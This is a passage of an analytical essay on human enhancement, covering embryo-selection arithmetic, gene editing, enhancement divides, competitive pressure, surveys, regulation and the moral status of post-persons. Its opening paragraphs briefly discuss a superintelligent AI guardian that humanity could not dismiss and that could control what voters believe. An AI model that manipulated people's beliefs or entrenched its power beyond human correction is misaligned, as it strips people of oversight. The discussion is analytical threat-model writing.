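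The bargain could turn out well for people alive today and still be disastrous for their descendants. People would have no protection if their manager changed its mind, and the risk of that adds up over time. If the chance is 0.1% a year, someone with 50 years left to live faces a risk of about 5%, which may be lower than the risks she already runs. Over a thousand years, the risk rises to 63%. Humanity would also give up whatever it might have done beyond Earth, though a reader who cares mainly about people already alive will not count this as a great loss.

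Much therefore depends on whether people could end the arrangement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost both their influence and every realistic means of getting it back, so depending on an AI for a while isn't enough. This seems the right place to draw the line. People would be remarkably lucky to have a guardian that cured diseases, prevented wars and would give up power after a fair vote. But management they could never end would be a catastrophe even if they were well cared for, since they could never correct a mistake the superintelligence had made about them.

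A vote to dismiss the guardian would mean little if the guardian could control what voters believed. The protector god fails this test, however kind it is, because people can't dismiss a ruler they don't know they have. Tegmark told IEEE Spectrum in *Max Tegmark on Superintelligent AI, Cosmic Apocalypse, and Life 3.0* that he had tried to make all twelve of his scenarios sound as positive as possible, but still had misgivings about every one.

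## How far apart could enhanced and unenhanced humans grow?

Enhanced people could leave everyone else behind, or rule them, only if they were much more capable, and as of late 2026 no technology can make people that capable. Companies do sell one product meant to raise a child's intelligence, which lets parents choose among embryos they already have. Even by the seller's own figures, it adds only about half a standard deviation.

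### Choosing among embryos

Thousands of genetic variants affect intelligence, most of them very slightly. A polygenic score adds up their estimated effects. Couples who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos, so a company can score each one and the couple can try the highest-scoring one first.

In 2019, the gain from choosing embryos by genetic score looked small. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, by Karavani and colleagues, estimated an average gain of about 2.5 IQ points, or 2.5 cm for parents who selected for height, when choosing among about five usable embryos. Ten embryos would have raised the IQ gain only to about 3 points. Karavani and colleagues also tested a height score on 28 real families. The child with the highest predicted height was the tallest in only seven of them and was shorter than the family average in five, according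 to Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work*.

In September 2026 Nucleus Genomics, a New York company, claimed much more, announcing a model that it said could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points". According to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026), the 14 points are the expected gap between the best and worst of ten embryos. Parents who chose the best embryo instead of a random one would gain about 7 points, or about 5 with five embryos.

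Anyone can check the company's arithmetic. Let *r* be the correlation between the score and actual ability. Let *m<sub>n</sub>* be how far the best of *n* random draws from a normal distribution lies above the average, in standard deviations. IQ has a standard deviation of 15, so the average gain *G* is

$$G = 15 \times \frac{r}{\sqrt{2}} \times m_n$$

The formula includes √2 because embryos from the same couple share much of their DNA, so their scores vary less than those of strangers. Nucleus says its score explains about 19% of the variance in ability between siblings, which makes *r* about 0.44. On average, the best of ten embryos scores 1.54 standard deviations above the mean and the best of five scores 1.16 above, which gives gains of 7.1 and 5.4 points, matching the company's figures. Solving the same formula for *r* shows that the 2019 estimate assumed a score that explained only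 about 4% of the variance.

The claim therefore depends on the 19%, which the company measured itself. It used about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry in the UK Biobank, a large British medical database, and adjusted the result for the unreliability of the reasoning test. Siblings are the right people to compare because they share a family background, which a score can otherwise pick up along with genes. The historian Emily Merchant, quoted by UC Davis, says the latest score for educational attainment explains about 15% of the variance among unrelated white Americans but only about 5% among siblings, and almost none among people of colour.

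The American advertising industry's watchdog recommended in September that Nucleus stop implying it could accurately pick out the smartest embryo. Nucleus said it would appeal. The recommendation is reasonable even if the 19% figure is correct. If siblings' abilities correlate at about 0.5, a child from the top-scoring embryo of ten would outscore a child from a randomly chosen one only about 69% of the time. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine had concluded in December 2025 that the technology was unproven and that clinics shouldn't use it yet.

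Many embryos also never become children. *PEStimate*, a model of screening for disease, accounts for failed implantations and finds that earlier forecasts overestimated the benefit. The same correction applies to intelligence. If each embryo has a 50% chance of leading to a birth, regardless of its score, the gain from five embryos falls from about 5 points to 3, and the gain from ten falls from 7 to 5.

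Better scores won't raise these numbers much. Nucleus says its score captures about 62% of the effect of common genetic variants. A score that captured all of it would yield about 9 points from ten embryos. The independent writer Gwern, in *Embryo selection*, reached the same limit from older data, while *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* puts it nearer 6. The gain also grows slowly with the number of embryos. With the score Nucleus describes, a couple would need about a thousand embryos to gain 15 points.

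Researchers who reviewed the evidence expect a smaller benefit than Nucleus does. In NDTV's *Want A Tall, Smart Child?*, they put the likely gain at "perhaps a few IQ points" and call the predictions extremely uncertain. They point out that the scores are based on people now in their fifties and sixties, and the same variants may have different effects on children growing up in a different environment. A variant can also affect several traits, so parents who select for education might raise a child's risk of bipolar disorder.

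### Editing, drugs and implants

Heritable gene editing could in principle go further than selection, because it can give a child variants that neither parent has. Kornienko (2025), in *Creating Superhumans, Disrupting Human Nature*, writes that CRISPR, the most widely used editing method, is still not safe or reliable enough for human embryos, and that countries around the world ban heritable editing. Scientists have to edit a very early embryo for every cell to carry the change, because editing a child or adult reaches only some cells.

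Intelligence would be a particularly hard trait to edit because it depends on so many variants. Suppose each edit added a tenth of an IQ point. A gain of 15 points would take 150 edits, and if each had a 1% chance of doing serious harm, only about 22% of embryos would escape serious harm. Lifespan may be easier to change. In *Rational Freedom and Six Mistakes of a Bioconservative*, the philosopher Savulescu mentions a mouse that scientists engineered to live twice as long as an ordinary one, though nobody knows whether anything similar would work in people.

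Drugs can enhance people who are already alive, though not very well. Caffeine and prescription stimulants mostly help people who are tired, and the effect wears off. Brain implants have let some paralysed people move a cursor or speak through a computer, but they restore a lost ability, and a healthy person who can type or talk has little to gain from them so far. The technology for radical enhancement still isn't ready. Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, judged that it wasn't ready then but might be soon, given enough money and talent.

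### When a gap becomes a divide

Suppose unenhanced people have an average IQ of 100, and an enhancement moves everyone who has it up by *d* points without changing how much they vary. The difference between a random enhanced person and a random unenhanced one then has a standard deviation of 15√2, or about 21.2. The chance that the enhanced person scores higher is

$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{21.2}\right)$$

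where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given number of standard deviations.

| Shift in IQ points | Chance that the enhanced person scores higher | Unenhanced people above the enhanced average | Enhanced person's chance of exceeding 145, relative to an unenhanced person's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 55% | 43% | 1.7 times |
| 7 | 63% | 32% | 4 times |
| 15 | 76% | 16% | 17 times |
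| 30 | 92% | 2.3% | About 120 times |
| 60 | 99.8% | 0.003% | About 620 times |

If the average gap were 7 IQ points, a teacher with a mixed class would struggle to tell which children came from selected embryos, but at 60 points she would rarely be wrong. A sensible threshold for calling the groups distinct is about 30 points, or two standard deviations. If the groups are equally large, a graph of everyone's scores has one peak until the gap exceeds that threshold, and then it has two. Below the threshold, more people score midway between the two averages than at either average.

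The difference between the two groups would show much sooner at the top of the IQ range. If one person in a hundred had a 15-point enhancement, enhanced people would make up about 15% of everyone with an IQ above 145. People in a profession that recruited only from that level would notice them long before anyone else did.

Blackford discusses the philosopher Nicholas Agar's distinction between moderate enhancement, which brings people to levels within or close to what humans can already reach, and radical enhancement, which takes them far beyond. Agar's benchmarks for the human limit include Albert Einstein and the sprinter Usain Bolt. The last row of the table shows that a divide doesn't require radical enhancement. About one person in 30,000 today has an IQ of 160 or higher. If one group averaged 160 and the other averaged 100, the typical member of the first group would still be within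 the current human range, but the two groups would barely overlap.

IQ is a poor guide beyond that range because it ranks people against each other, and there is almost nobody to compare with. Within it, genes seem to produce differences of degree rather than kind. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult ‘polygenic g scores’* found that people three standard deviations above the average on a genetic score for intelligence did about one to two standard deviations better in cognitive and educational outcomes as adults. The relationship was linear, with no sudden change among high scorers.

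### Silver's classes and who marries whom

Parents could repeat the process in each generation, and Lee Silver's forecast in *Remaking Eden* (1997) depends on their doing so. He expected two classes, the "GenRich" and the "naturals", to eventually become separate species that could no longer have children together.

Suppose selection adds 7 points in each generation, and a share *p* of enhanced people have children with unenhanced partners. Those children start with half of the enhanced parent's inherited advantage and then get 7 points of their own from selection. The enhanced group's average advantage *x* stops growing when the new gain only makes up for the loss:

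$$x = x\left(1-\frac{p}{2}\right) + 7, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = \frac{14}{p}$$

If every enhanced person chose an unenhanced partner, the advantage would never exceed 14 points. If half did, it would level off at 28, just short of where the graph splits in two. If a quarter did, it could eventually reach 56. If none did, it would grow by 7 points each generation and reach 60 after about nine generations, or 270 years.

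The model's assumptions favor Silver. It uses the company's figure, ignores failed implantations, and assumes that parents never run out of useful variation and that unenhanced families never take up the technology. Even so, his classes would take two or three centuries to form, and only if enhanced people almost always married each other throughout that time. Editing could shorten this if it could add 20 or 30 points at once, but marriage between the groups would still limit the gap in the same way.

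### Would they become another species?

Kornienko thinks a separate species is very unlikely. Any two people differ at about 3 million of the base pairs that make up their DNA, or one in every thousand. A modern human and a Neanderthal would differ at about three in every thousand. She considers a lower threshold of two in every thousand, or roughly 6 million base pairs. Parents who wanted a healthier or cleverer child would make far too few changes to reach even that. The 150 edits in the earlier example would be one part in 20,000 of the extra 3 million needed.

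This is a good argument against a new species emerging, but we can't infer much about capability from it. Most of the 3 million genetic differences between two neighbours have no noticeable effect on what either can do, while a few well-chosen changes might matter a great deal. Two groups could therefore be very unequal in capability and still be genetically close. Even a large genetic difference may not be enough to make a new species, since humans and Neanderthals had fertile children together.

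Kornienko puts more weight on reproductive isolation, in which something stops two groups from having children with each other. Distance could isolate them, but this would take about a million years through natural evolution. She guesses, admittedly wildly, that gene editing might cut this to a thousand. Changes in attraction could isolate them faster. On one of the Galápagos islands, an immigrant finch bred with the local birds, and within two generations their large-beaked descendants were mating only with each other. Enhanced people might similarly lose interest in everyone else, but Kornienko doubts this would happen without exception unless a totalitarian state was watching them.

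Scientists might also deliberately create a barrier to interbreeding. They could alter the genes by which sperm and egg recognise each other, rearrange the chromosomes, or change the DNA in the mitochondria, the parts of the cell that supply its energy. Parents would have no reason to want this, because it would bring health risks and leave their child unable to have children with almost anyone alive. Kornienko concludes that creating a new species would require a regime that controlled reproduction on a scale no state has attempted.

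The bioethicist Rueda (2022), in *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity*, considers a new species biologically possible. Scientists might add genes from other animals, and the genetic differences could eventually prevent viable offspring. But he is describing the very long term, and he doesn't explain what would stop the two populations from interbreeding in the meantime. Kornienko asks what would happen if governments simply allowed parents to edit embryos. Both could be right, but her question is more useful for deciding what to allow this century.

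Her conclusion doesn't rule out Silver's separate classes, because people can live apart without any biological reason. European nobles married each other for centuries but could still have children with their servants. Kornienko notes that the history of racism shows people will treat others as a different kind of human regardless of genetics. If the public came to see enhanced people as a separate kind, it might idealise them or discriminate against them even if the difference was only 3 IQ points.

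A small difference would at least be hard to see. A person who grew from a selected embryo looks like anyone else, and test scores wouldn't identify them. People could divide into groups only by using records, such as a clinic's certificate that a family showed to prospective schools or in-laws. A society that wanted to prevent separate classes could keep such records private, which would be much easier than hiding a 60-point gap.

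### Enhancements that go out of date

Enhanced people might also differ too much from one another to form a single camp. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2019 that editing could make each generation obsolete, because people keep the genes they were born with. If the technology improved quickly, children born ten years later would have better edits, and those born ten years after that better ones still. Each enhanced child would soon become "yesterday's child". Sparrow didn't claim that such rapid progress was likely, but thought the harm it would cause should weigh heavily in any decision about enhancement.

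He expected people to suffer from this even when the enhancement was good in itself. Someone edited to live to 160 might spend his life regretting that his parents hadn't waited for an edit that would have let him live to 320. That person would also lose status, since people judge whether a life is long partly by how long others live.

Savulescu replies that a fast-changing world already does this to people. Computers and education go out of date, and average IQ scores rose for much of the twentieth century without anyone concluding that the young had made their parents obsolete. He thinks withholding the enhancement would be the real harm, and that a man denied an extra 80 years of life because later children might get 240 would have good reason to be furious. He also quotes two respondents, Riddle and Butler, who argue that a trait can become obsolete for some purpose but a person can't,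 because people don't exist to serve a purpose.

To address the regret, he suggests a rule against freezing embryos for long periods. A son has a complaint if his parents could have kept the same embryo frozen for ten years and given it better edits. But if waiting would have meant using a different egg and sperm, the child would have been someone else, so the son lost nothing by being born when he was.

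This answers the son's complaint against his parents fairly well, but it doesn't help him compete for a job against someone ten years younger with better edits. Savulescu's comparison with rising IQ scores is more reassuring if enhancement adds a few points per decade than if it adds thirty, and he accepts that speed is the main problem.

If Sparrow is right, though, enhanced people would be divided among themselves. Suppose the available gain rises by a point each year, starting from nothing. After 50 years, newborns get 50 points, twenty-year-olds have 30, forty-year-olds have 10, and people over fifty have none. Every level is occupied, and most people have a relative at a different one. Kornienko also expects variety because parents want different things. Some would choose musical talent and others strength, kindness or the pushiness to succeed on Wall Street. Bostrom expected this continuum,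 and Sparrow's argument adds date of birth as another source of it.

Two separate groups could still form if progress came in a single jump. If clinics went from offering no enhancement to adding 60 points within a couple of years, and then stalled, everyone born before the jump would be in one group and every enhanced child born after it in the other. Nothing in current genetic technology suggests such a jump.

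### Faster than genes

Genetic enhancement is slow. An embryo that parents choose in 2026 won't be a thirty-year-old engineer until the late 2050s, and the next round of selection has to wait until she has children. Ordinary neurons and the size of her skull will also limit her brain. An implant could avoid the delay, because surgeons can put it into an adult and engineers can update its software overnight. This would also ease Sparrow's problem, since older users could get the latest version until it required new hardware.

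An emulated mind would escape the second limit as well. If it ran a thousand times faster than a brain, it would finish a 2,000-hour working year in two hours, and a thousand such copies would do a million years of work every year. IQ points are a poor way to express this advantage, which no unenhanced person, however gifted, would match.

Emulations also avoid the intermarriage that slows the growth of a genetic gap. An emulation reproduces by copying itself, so it needs no partner and its copies lose none of its advantage. Kornienko's case against a new species depends on people continuing to have children together, and she treats mind uploading separately, as a change so radical that it's unclear whether the result would still be human. Blackford traces a similar idea to the scientist J. D. Bernal, who in 1929 imagined people rebuilding their bodies into a range of specialised forms. Bernal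 thought those who wanted this and those who didn't would settle their dispute by "the splitting of the human", with one part staying as it was and the other "groping unsteadily beyond it". Because this split would come from people choosing different lives, it could take years instead of centuries.

The effect of close integration with AI is harder to predict because unenhanced people can use AI too. Suppose one lawyer can draft one contract a day unaided and another can draft two, and the same AI system lets each draft a hundred more. The second lawyer's lead falls from 100% to about 1%. In this case, shared AI would shrink the gap between people, including any genetic gap.

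If an implant let the second lawyer direct ten times as many AI systems as she could with a keyboard, she would draft about a thousand contracts a day while her colleague drafted a hundred. This assumes that the work is limited by how much direction she can give. An AI that needed little direction would do almost as well with her colleague directing it by keyboard, or with nobody directing it. People joined to AI systems could be far ahead of everyone else while those systems still needed their direction, but that period might be short, and by its end the AI would be the more capable successor.

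## What pressures would an enhancement divide put on a society?

If a lawyer gets an implant that lets her direct more AI systems, her colleague may feel he has to get one too. If he does and the number of clients stays the same, both have had brain surgery and have no more work than before. A much smaller advantage could set off the same race, because a college with one place left has to choose between two applicants even when they are almost equal.

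### Competition for jobs and school places

Suppose two people want the same things, and each loses 3 in money, time and risk if she enhances. If only one enhances, she takes 5 from the other, perhaps by winning a college place. The table compares an enhancement that only improves a person's rank with one that also gives her a benefit of 4, even if everyone else enhances too. Each pair lists the first person's result and then the second's.

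| | Rank only | Rank plus a benefit of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither enhances | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Only the first enhances | 2, −5 | 6, −5 |
| Only the second enhances | −5, 2 | −5, 6 |
| Both enhance | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |

If only rank matters, each person does best to enhance whatever the other does. She gets 2 instead of 0 if the other holds back, and −3 instead of −5 if the other enhances. So both enhance, and each ends up 3 worse off than if neither had. With the extra benefit, both still enhance, but each ends up 1 better off. Someone too poor or too old to enhance loses 5 when the other person does, with or without the extra benefit.

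Let *c* be the cost, *t* the amount that one person takes from the other, and *b* the benefit that doesn't depend on rank. Enhancing pays for each person if *b* + *t* is more than *c*, but it leaves both better off only if *b* alone is more than *c*. They run a wasteful race when

$$b < c < b + t$$

A positional good is one whose value depends on having more of it than others do. Height is mostly positional, since nobody would stand out more if everyone grew by five centimetres. A stimulant that helps a student in an exam is almost purely positional if the number of top grades is fixed. Protection from Alzheimer's disease is not positional, because it is worth having even if everyone has it. Long life is mostly non-positional too, despite Sparrow's point about status.

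Intelligence is harder to classify. Meyer, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Public views on polygenic screening of embryos*, asked Americans to imagine a service that raised their child's chance of attending one of the top 100 colleges from 3% to 5%. Because those colleges have a limited number of places, if half of all families used the service and their children's chance rose to 5%, other children's chance would fall to 1%. If every family used it, every child's chance would be 3% again.

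The philosopher Allen Buchanan thinks critics pay too much attention to the competitive side of enhancement. Literacy also helps people compete, but its main value comes from living among others who can read, and he expects better memory or attention to work in the same way. An enhanced chemist might take an unenhanced chemist's job and then invent a drug that saves the life of the one who lost it. If such gains were worth more to her than the job, she would be better off overall. But she would lose the job at once, while the drug might take decades and would help her only if she fell ill.

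### Will everyone be able to afford it?

Richard Hayes, then head of the Center for Genetics and Society, told a scientific meeting in 2006 that the most privileged people would quickly adopt enhancement to widen their lead. The science journalist Ronald Bailey calls concerns about an enhancement divide "largely illusory" in *The Case for Enhancing People* (The New Atlantis, 2011). He expects the first useful enhancements to be pills and injections, available to nearly everyone who wanted them. Safe genetic engineering would arrive later and gradually, and parents would use it to give their children genes that luckier children already have. He thinks this would probably reduce inequality.

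Bailey also expects prices to fall. He notes that HIV drugs cost about $15,000 a year per person but would probably cost less than $300 once their patents expired. This precedent fits drugs, which are usually cheap to copy once developed, better than it fits embryo screening. Parents who screen embryos must also pay for IVF, which takes hormone injections, surgery to collect eggs and hours of skilled laboratory work. Meyer and colleagues point to stem cell research that could make IVF much cheaper.

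Some people would also miss out permanently. Someone who couldn't afford a mobile phone in 1995 could buy one in 2005, but an adult can't have her genes edited as an embryo. Cheaper editing would help her children, but she would compete for the rest of her career against people born a few years later to richer parents. Bailey's argument works much better for drugs and implants, which adults can start using once they can afford them.

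Critics worry most that an early lead would compound. Meyer and colleagues warn that gains could build on one another over several generations, much as families pass on wealth. But a head start alone wouldn't make the lead grow. Suppose rich families begin one generation early and gain 7 IQ points, and then everyone gets the same technology. If the two groups never mix, the lead stays at 7 points. If half of the early group have children with partners outside it, the lead shrinks by a quarter each generation, to about 3 points after three generations.

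The lead would grow only if each point of it helped a family buy more than a quarter of a point extra for the next generation, through higher earnings or access to better clinics. This could happen while the technology is still improving and the newest version is expensive, but it seems unlikely once the technology has matured and public clinics offer it. So Bailey could be right about the long run even if the first two generations were very unequal.

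### Who would use it?

Willingness, as well as price, would affect who used embryo screening. In January 2022, Meyer and colleagues surveyed 6,823 American adults, who were told to assume that the service was free and safe and that they were already having IVF. On average, respondents put their chance of using it to improve their child's college prospects at 43%, compared with 34% for gene editing and 69% for a preparation course for the SAT, the US college admissions test.

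University graduates were more interested in screening than other people (48% to 40%), so making it free would not remove the class difference. The gap was slightly wider for SAT courses (78% to 67%). Genetic scores also predict much less for people without European ancestry, so a Nigerian couple could pay the same price as a Danish couple and get far less for it.

Other surveys differ on how many people approve. In a 2023 survey of more than 1,400 American adults by researchers at Harvard Medical School, 72% approved of screening embryos with genetic scores in general and 11% disapproved, but only about a third approved of using the scores to predict traits unrelated to disease (Dutchen, 2024, *Study Reveals Public Opinion on Polygenic Embryo Screening for IVF*). Awad, Colombatto and colleagues, in *Public perceptions of polygenic testing and embryo selection for non-medical traits*, found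 that more than half of 1,467 Americans supported testing for such traits. Support may have been higher because their examples included antisocial behaviour and low intelligence, and parents may find it easier to accept avoiding a bad trait than choosing a good one.

According to Medical Xpress (2024), 92% of the Harvard respondents were at least slightly concerned that screening would create false expectations about the child, and about half were very or extremely concerned about bad outcomes for individuals or society. Even so, 82% were at least slightly interested in using it if they were already having IVF, and 30% would consider having IVF just to get it. EPPC's *Embryo Genetic Screening Polling and Policies* (2025) reports that four in five voters have at least some concerns. EPPC is a conservative think tank that campaigns for regulation, but its figure is no higher than Harvard's.

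All of these figures measure attitudes or intentions. Awad and colleagues caution that stated willingness may not match what parents do with real embryos and scores. Buyers are also likely to be richer than the people surveyed, since they have to pay for IVF as well as the test.

### Pressure on people who would rather not

Many Americans expect people to feel pressure to get an enhancement that they themselves don't want. For the Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement*, Rainie, Funk and colleagues (2022) asked 10,260 American adults about a brain implant that would let people process information far more quickly and accurately. They found that 78% wouldn't want the implant and 60% thought most people would feel pressure to get it if it became widespread, so at least 38% must have given both answers.

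Respondents expected even more pressure on parents. They split almost evenly, 48% to 49%, on whether they would want gene editing to greatly reduce their own baby's risk of serious disease. But 73% thought most parents would feel pressure to get it.

Meyer and colleagues tested a mild version of this pressure. They told half of their respondents that one in ten people in a similar position used the service, and the other half that nine in ten did. The higher figure raised people's stated chance of using embryo screening by 5 percentage points, and of using gene editing or SAT courses by 4. The effects are small for such a big difference in popularity. But respondents had only read a sentence about other people, and they wouldn't lose a job or a school place by refusing, whereas in the game the pressure comes from that loss.

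Bailey cites the Amish as proof that people can turn down technology and live peacefully beside those who use it. The Amish can do this partly because they run their own schools and many work on farms or in small businesses within their communities. An unenhanced accountant in a large city has no such community to support her, and her employer could replace her if she refuses an implant.

Pressure could come from the government too. Buchanan suggests that if an enhancement made people much more productive, a state that left some citizens without it might be as much at fault as one that left them illiterate. Bailey, who is usually optimistic, worries that voters might then impose the enhancement on people who objected. A state that pays for something usually wants people to use it, and most countries require children to go to school whether or not their parents approve.

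### Prejudice in both directions

People already seem ready to think less of enhanced people. Castelo, Schmitt and Sarvary (2019), in *Human or Robot?*, ran three studies of products that radically improve mental abilities. In the first, participants dehumanized people who used the products to exceed normal levels of ability, seeing them as less capable of emotion and more like robots. They didn't dehumanize people who used the same products to restore a lost ability. The more participants dehumanized users, the less they wanted the product themselves.

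The effect went away in the second study when Castelo and colleagues stressed that someone might enhance herself to help others. In the third, an online advertising campaign with that message also did well. This suggests that people were reacting to what they assumed about the user's motives as much as to the technology. A surgeon who enhanced her memory to save patients might therefore face less hostility than a banker who did it to beat his rivals.

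The pattern fits the Pew results, in which 77% favoured brain implants to help paralysed people move, but only 25% favoured implants that would let people search the internet by thought. *Served by a cyborg*, by Hess, Mende and colleagues, studied how customers react to staff who use technology to exceed natural human limits. MSI's summary of the research, *How Will Consumers Respond to Cyborg Service?*, warns that patients may see enhanced health workers as less human, less warm and less competent. The lower rating for competence is surprising, since the technology is meant to make staff better at their jobs.

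These studies tested brief reactions to strangers or products. A person might think of an enhanced stranger as robotic and still be fond of an enhanced sister. *Cognitive Enhancement*, a review of open questions about the psychology of enhancement, calls for research on whether people are willing to work with colleagues who are enhanced in different ways.

Researchers know even less about how prejudiced enhanced people would be against everyone else, because there are no radically enhanced people to study, so they can only ask what the public expects. *Americans worried about using gene editing, brain chip implants and synthetic blood* (2016) describes Pew's earlier survey of more than 4,700 adults, in which 63% expected enhanced people to feel superior to everyone else (UPI, 2016). In the same survey, 73% expected brain chips to increase inequality because only the wealthy could get them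 at first. In 2021, 57% expected chips to widen the gap between richer and poorer Americans, but Pew had changed the wording, so the lower figure isn't good evidence that people have become less worried.

Prejudice against enhanced people could slow the race, at least for a while. Suppose the only enhanced person in the rank-only game loses 3 in friendship and trust. She gets −1 instead of 2, so neither person wants to go first. But if one of them enhances anyway and the stigma fades as more people join, the other still does better by following, which gives −3, than by staying unenhanced, which gives −5. A society could therefore stay almost entirely unenhanced for years and then change quickly.

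Present hostility to brain implants may be a poor guide to what people will want once their neighbours have them. Meyer and colleagues recall that most Americans objected to IVF in a 1969 poll, but in 1978, one month after the first IVF baby was born, more than 60% supported it and said they would consider using it.

### Leaving shared institutions

Even without hostility, enhanced people might withdraw from institutions they share with everyone else. Suppose a town has one health insurance scheme, and medical care costs an average of $6,000 a year for each unenhanced member and $2,000 for each enhanced one. If the two groups are the same size and everyone pays the same premium, that premium is $4,000. Enhanced members could halve their premiums by setting up their own scheme, but this would raise premiums for everyone else by 50%.

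Schools could lose enhanced pupils in a similar way. If some children finished the normal curriculum at twelve, their parents would want a different school, and the old one would lose the parents most likely to notice bad teaching and complain. Those parents might still pay taxes for the old school, but they would have less reason to vote for higher ones. In this mild form of disengagement, enhanced people stay in the country but stop depending on the same services as everyone else.

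Bailey answers such fears by arguing that political equality has never rested on biology. Aristocracy and slavery were common when everyone was unenhanced, and they declined because people's ideals changed. This is a good reason to think equal rights can survive unequal abilities. But people with equal rights don't have to share schools or insurance schemes, and rich people already leave shared ones when they can afford something better.

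James Hughes, who also defends enhancement, concedes that differences in ability make solidarity harder. In a letter in *Hughes, Bostrom Respond to Agar in Hastings Center Report* (2007), he asks whether society should let posthumans remove all their fellow-feeling for ordinary humans, and says that keeping the capacity for solidarity will mean limiting what people may do to themselves. Under such limits, a family that sympathizes with ordinary humans could still choose the cheaper insurance.

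If an enhancement is like literacy, as Buchanan suggests, and is worth more when others have it too, enhanced people have a reason to help their neighbours get it, but also a reason to move to places where most people already have it. They would be more likely to share a drug that works in adults. A gene edit that works only in embryos would do nothing for their neighbours, so moving would be the quicker way to live among enhanced people.

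### Remedies

Hughes would address unequal access to enhancement by expanding it, as societies have tried to do with literacy and laptops. Savulescu suggests distributing enhancements fairly, perhaps outside the market. In the game with a benefit of 4, paying for someone who can't afford to enhance turns her loss of 5 into a benefit of 4, since she no longer bears the cost. But a government would also end up paying for positional goods. In the rank-only game, it would spend 6 on two enhancements and leave both people where they started. Officials would struggle to tell positional enhancements from the others, because parents and clinics would describe nearly every enhancement as good for the child's health or happiness.

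A tax on enhancement, which Savulescu credits to the commentators Gray and Gorin, could in theory discourage enhancements that only raise a person's rank while allowing those with enough other benefits. In the game, each player who enhances leaves the other 5 worse off, whether or not the other has enhanced too. If enhancers had to pay the other player that 5, they would enhance only when the benefit apart from rank was greater than the cost of enhancing. Neither player would enhance for rank alone. If the other benefit were 4, an enhancer would come out 1 ahead, and someone who couldn't enhance would lose nothing. But nobody knows how to measure the 5. A flat tax set at the wrong level could stop middle-class parents from protecting their children against disease while hardly deterring a billionaire who wanted a taller son.

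Licensing would let a regulator approve some uses and refuse others. In Pew's survey, 68% said they would find robotic exoskeletons for manual work more acceptable if users needed a licence. Britain has regulated embryo selection since 1991. In Reason's *Transhumanism and the Limits of Democracy*, Bailey describes a case that he thinks shows the danger of such regulation. In 2002, Michelle and Jayson Whitaker asked the British regulator to let them choose an embryo whose tissue matched their son Charlie, who had a rare anaemia and needed a blood transfusion every three weeks. The regulator refused on ethical grounds. The couple went to the United States for the procedure, and their son James was born in 2003. Doctors treated Charlie with stem cells from James's umbilical cord, and six years later both boys were reportedly healthy.

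Bailey concludes that regulators should judge only whether a treatment is safe and effective, and leave moral questions to the people involved. He points out that 30 American states passed laws for sterilising people they considered unfit, and that doctors had sterilised about 66,000 people under them by the 1960s. That history is a strong reason to distrust any official who decides which children are desirable. But a regulator who followed Bailey's rule would have to approve a safe enhancement that only moved one child ahead of another. The Whitakers' journey also shows a weakness of national licences, since families with money can travel to a country that will treat them.

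About 70 countries already don't permit heritable gene editing, according to Meyer and colleagues. A ban on enhancement would be ideal in the rank-only game, since it leaves both people at 0 instead of −3. With a benefit of 4, though, a ban makes both worse off. Savulescu also objects that it is wrong to make some people's lives worse just so that nobody gets ahead. He compares it to refusing to extend a child's life from five years to ten because other people could go from 40 to 80. A less drastic option is a cap that, for example, allows edits letting people live to 160 but no longer, although Savulescu's objection would apply to that too.

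Anti-discrimination law could protect both enhanced and unenhanced people. It could bar a hospital from rejecting an enhanced nurse because patients found her robotic, or a firm from rejecting an unenhanced applicant because of her genes. Some American states have already banned employers from requiring staff to have implants. Savulescu also cites Riddle and Butler, who would follow the disability rights movement in removing barriers, for example by designing jobs that unenhanced people can do.

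These laws deal with prejudice much better than with real differences in performance. With an average gap of 7 IQ points, an employer who always hired the higher scorer from a pair of applicants, one enhanced and one not, would choose the enhanced one 63% of the time without asking who was enhanced. With a gap of 60 points, that would rise to 99.8%, and the employer could follow the law while hiring almost no unenhanced applicants.

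## Would enhanced people have a higher moral status?

An employer who rejects someone because of her genes wrongs her, because she and the employer have equal moral status however much their abilities differ. People don't give animals the same status. A researcher may infect a monkey to test a vaccine, but infecting an unwilling human would be a crime. If enhanced people outranked everyone else as humans outrank monkeys, they might have the right to treat unenhanced people as humans treat monkeys. Unenhanced people would then have equal rights only for as long as enhanced people chose to grant them.

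Moral status is the standing that determines which rights a being has and how strongly others must respect them. According to *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status*, people usually credit ordinary adults with "full moral status", which they all hold equally, and animals with something less. The word "full" suggests that nothing could stand higher, but there is a simple argument that something could:

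1. Persons have a higher moral status than animals because of their mental capacities, such as the ability to reason about what to do.
2. Enhancement could raise these capacities far beyond those of any present human.
3. Greatly enhanced people might therefore have a higher moral status than ordinary persons.
4. They could then rightly sacrifice ordinary persons in some cases where ordinary persons may not sacrifice each other.

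Philosophers call a being with this higher status a "post-person". Not every posthuman would be one. *Weak transhumanism* gives the example of an enhancement that only lets someone run at 100 miles per hour. The runner would be radically enhanced, but there would be no reason to think she had a higher moral status.

### Is personhood a threshold?

Allen Buchanan denies that greater capacities would bring a higher moral status. He thinks a person is someone who can reason about what to do, give reasons for her actions and ask others for theirs. Once she can do this, how well she does it doesn't affect her status. Neiders (2015), in *Can There Be Post-Persons and What Can We Learn*, compares personhood to a driver's licence, which gives good and bad drivers the same rights. Buchanan doesn't claim to have proved that a threshold above personhood is impossible, but he won't believe in one until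 somebody describes it.

His view explains why people who reason well and people who reason badly count equally. Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, replies that a weaker kind of threshold would explain this too. No improvement above a strong threshold changes a being's status, while above a weak one, moderate improvements make no difference but large enough ones could. A language school sorts students this way into introductory, intermediate and advanced Spanish. Two intermediate students may differ a great deal and still take the same lessons, but one who learns enough moves up. If everyone alive today is at the same level, they all have equal moral status, but a posthuman might still have a higher one.

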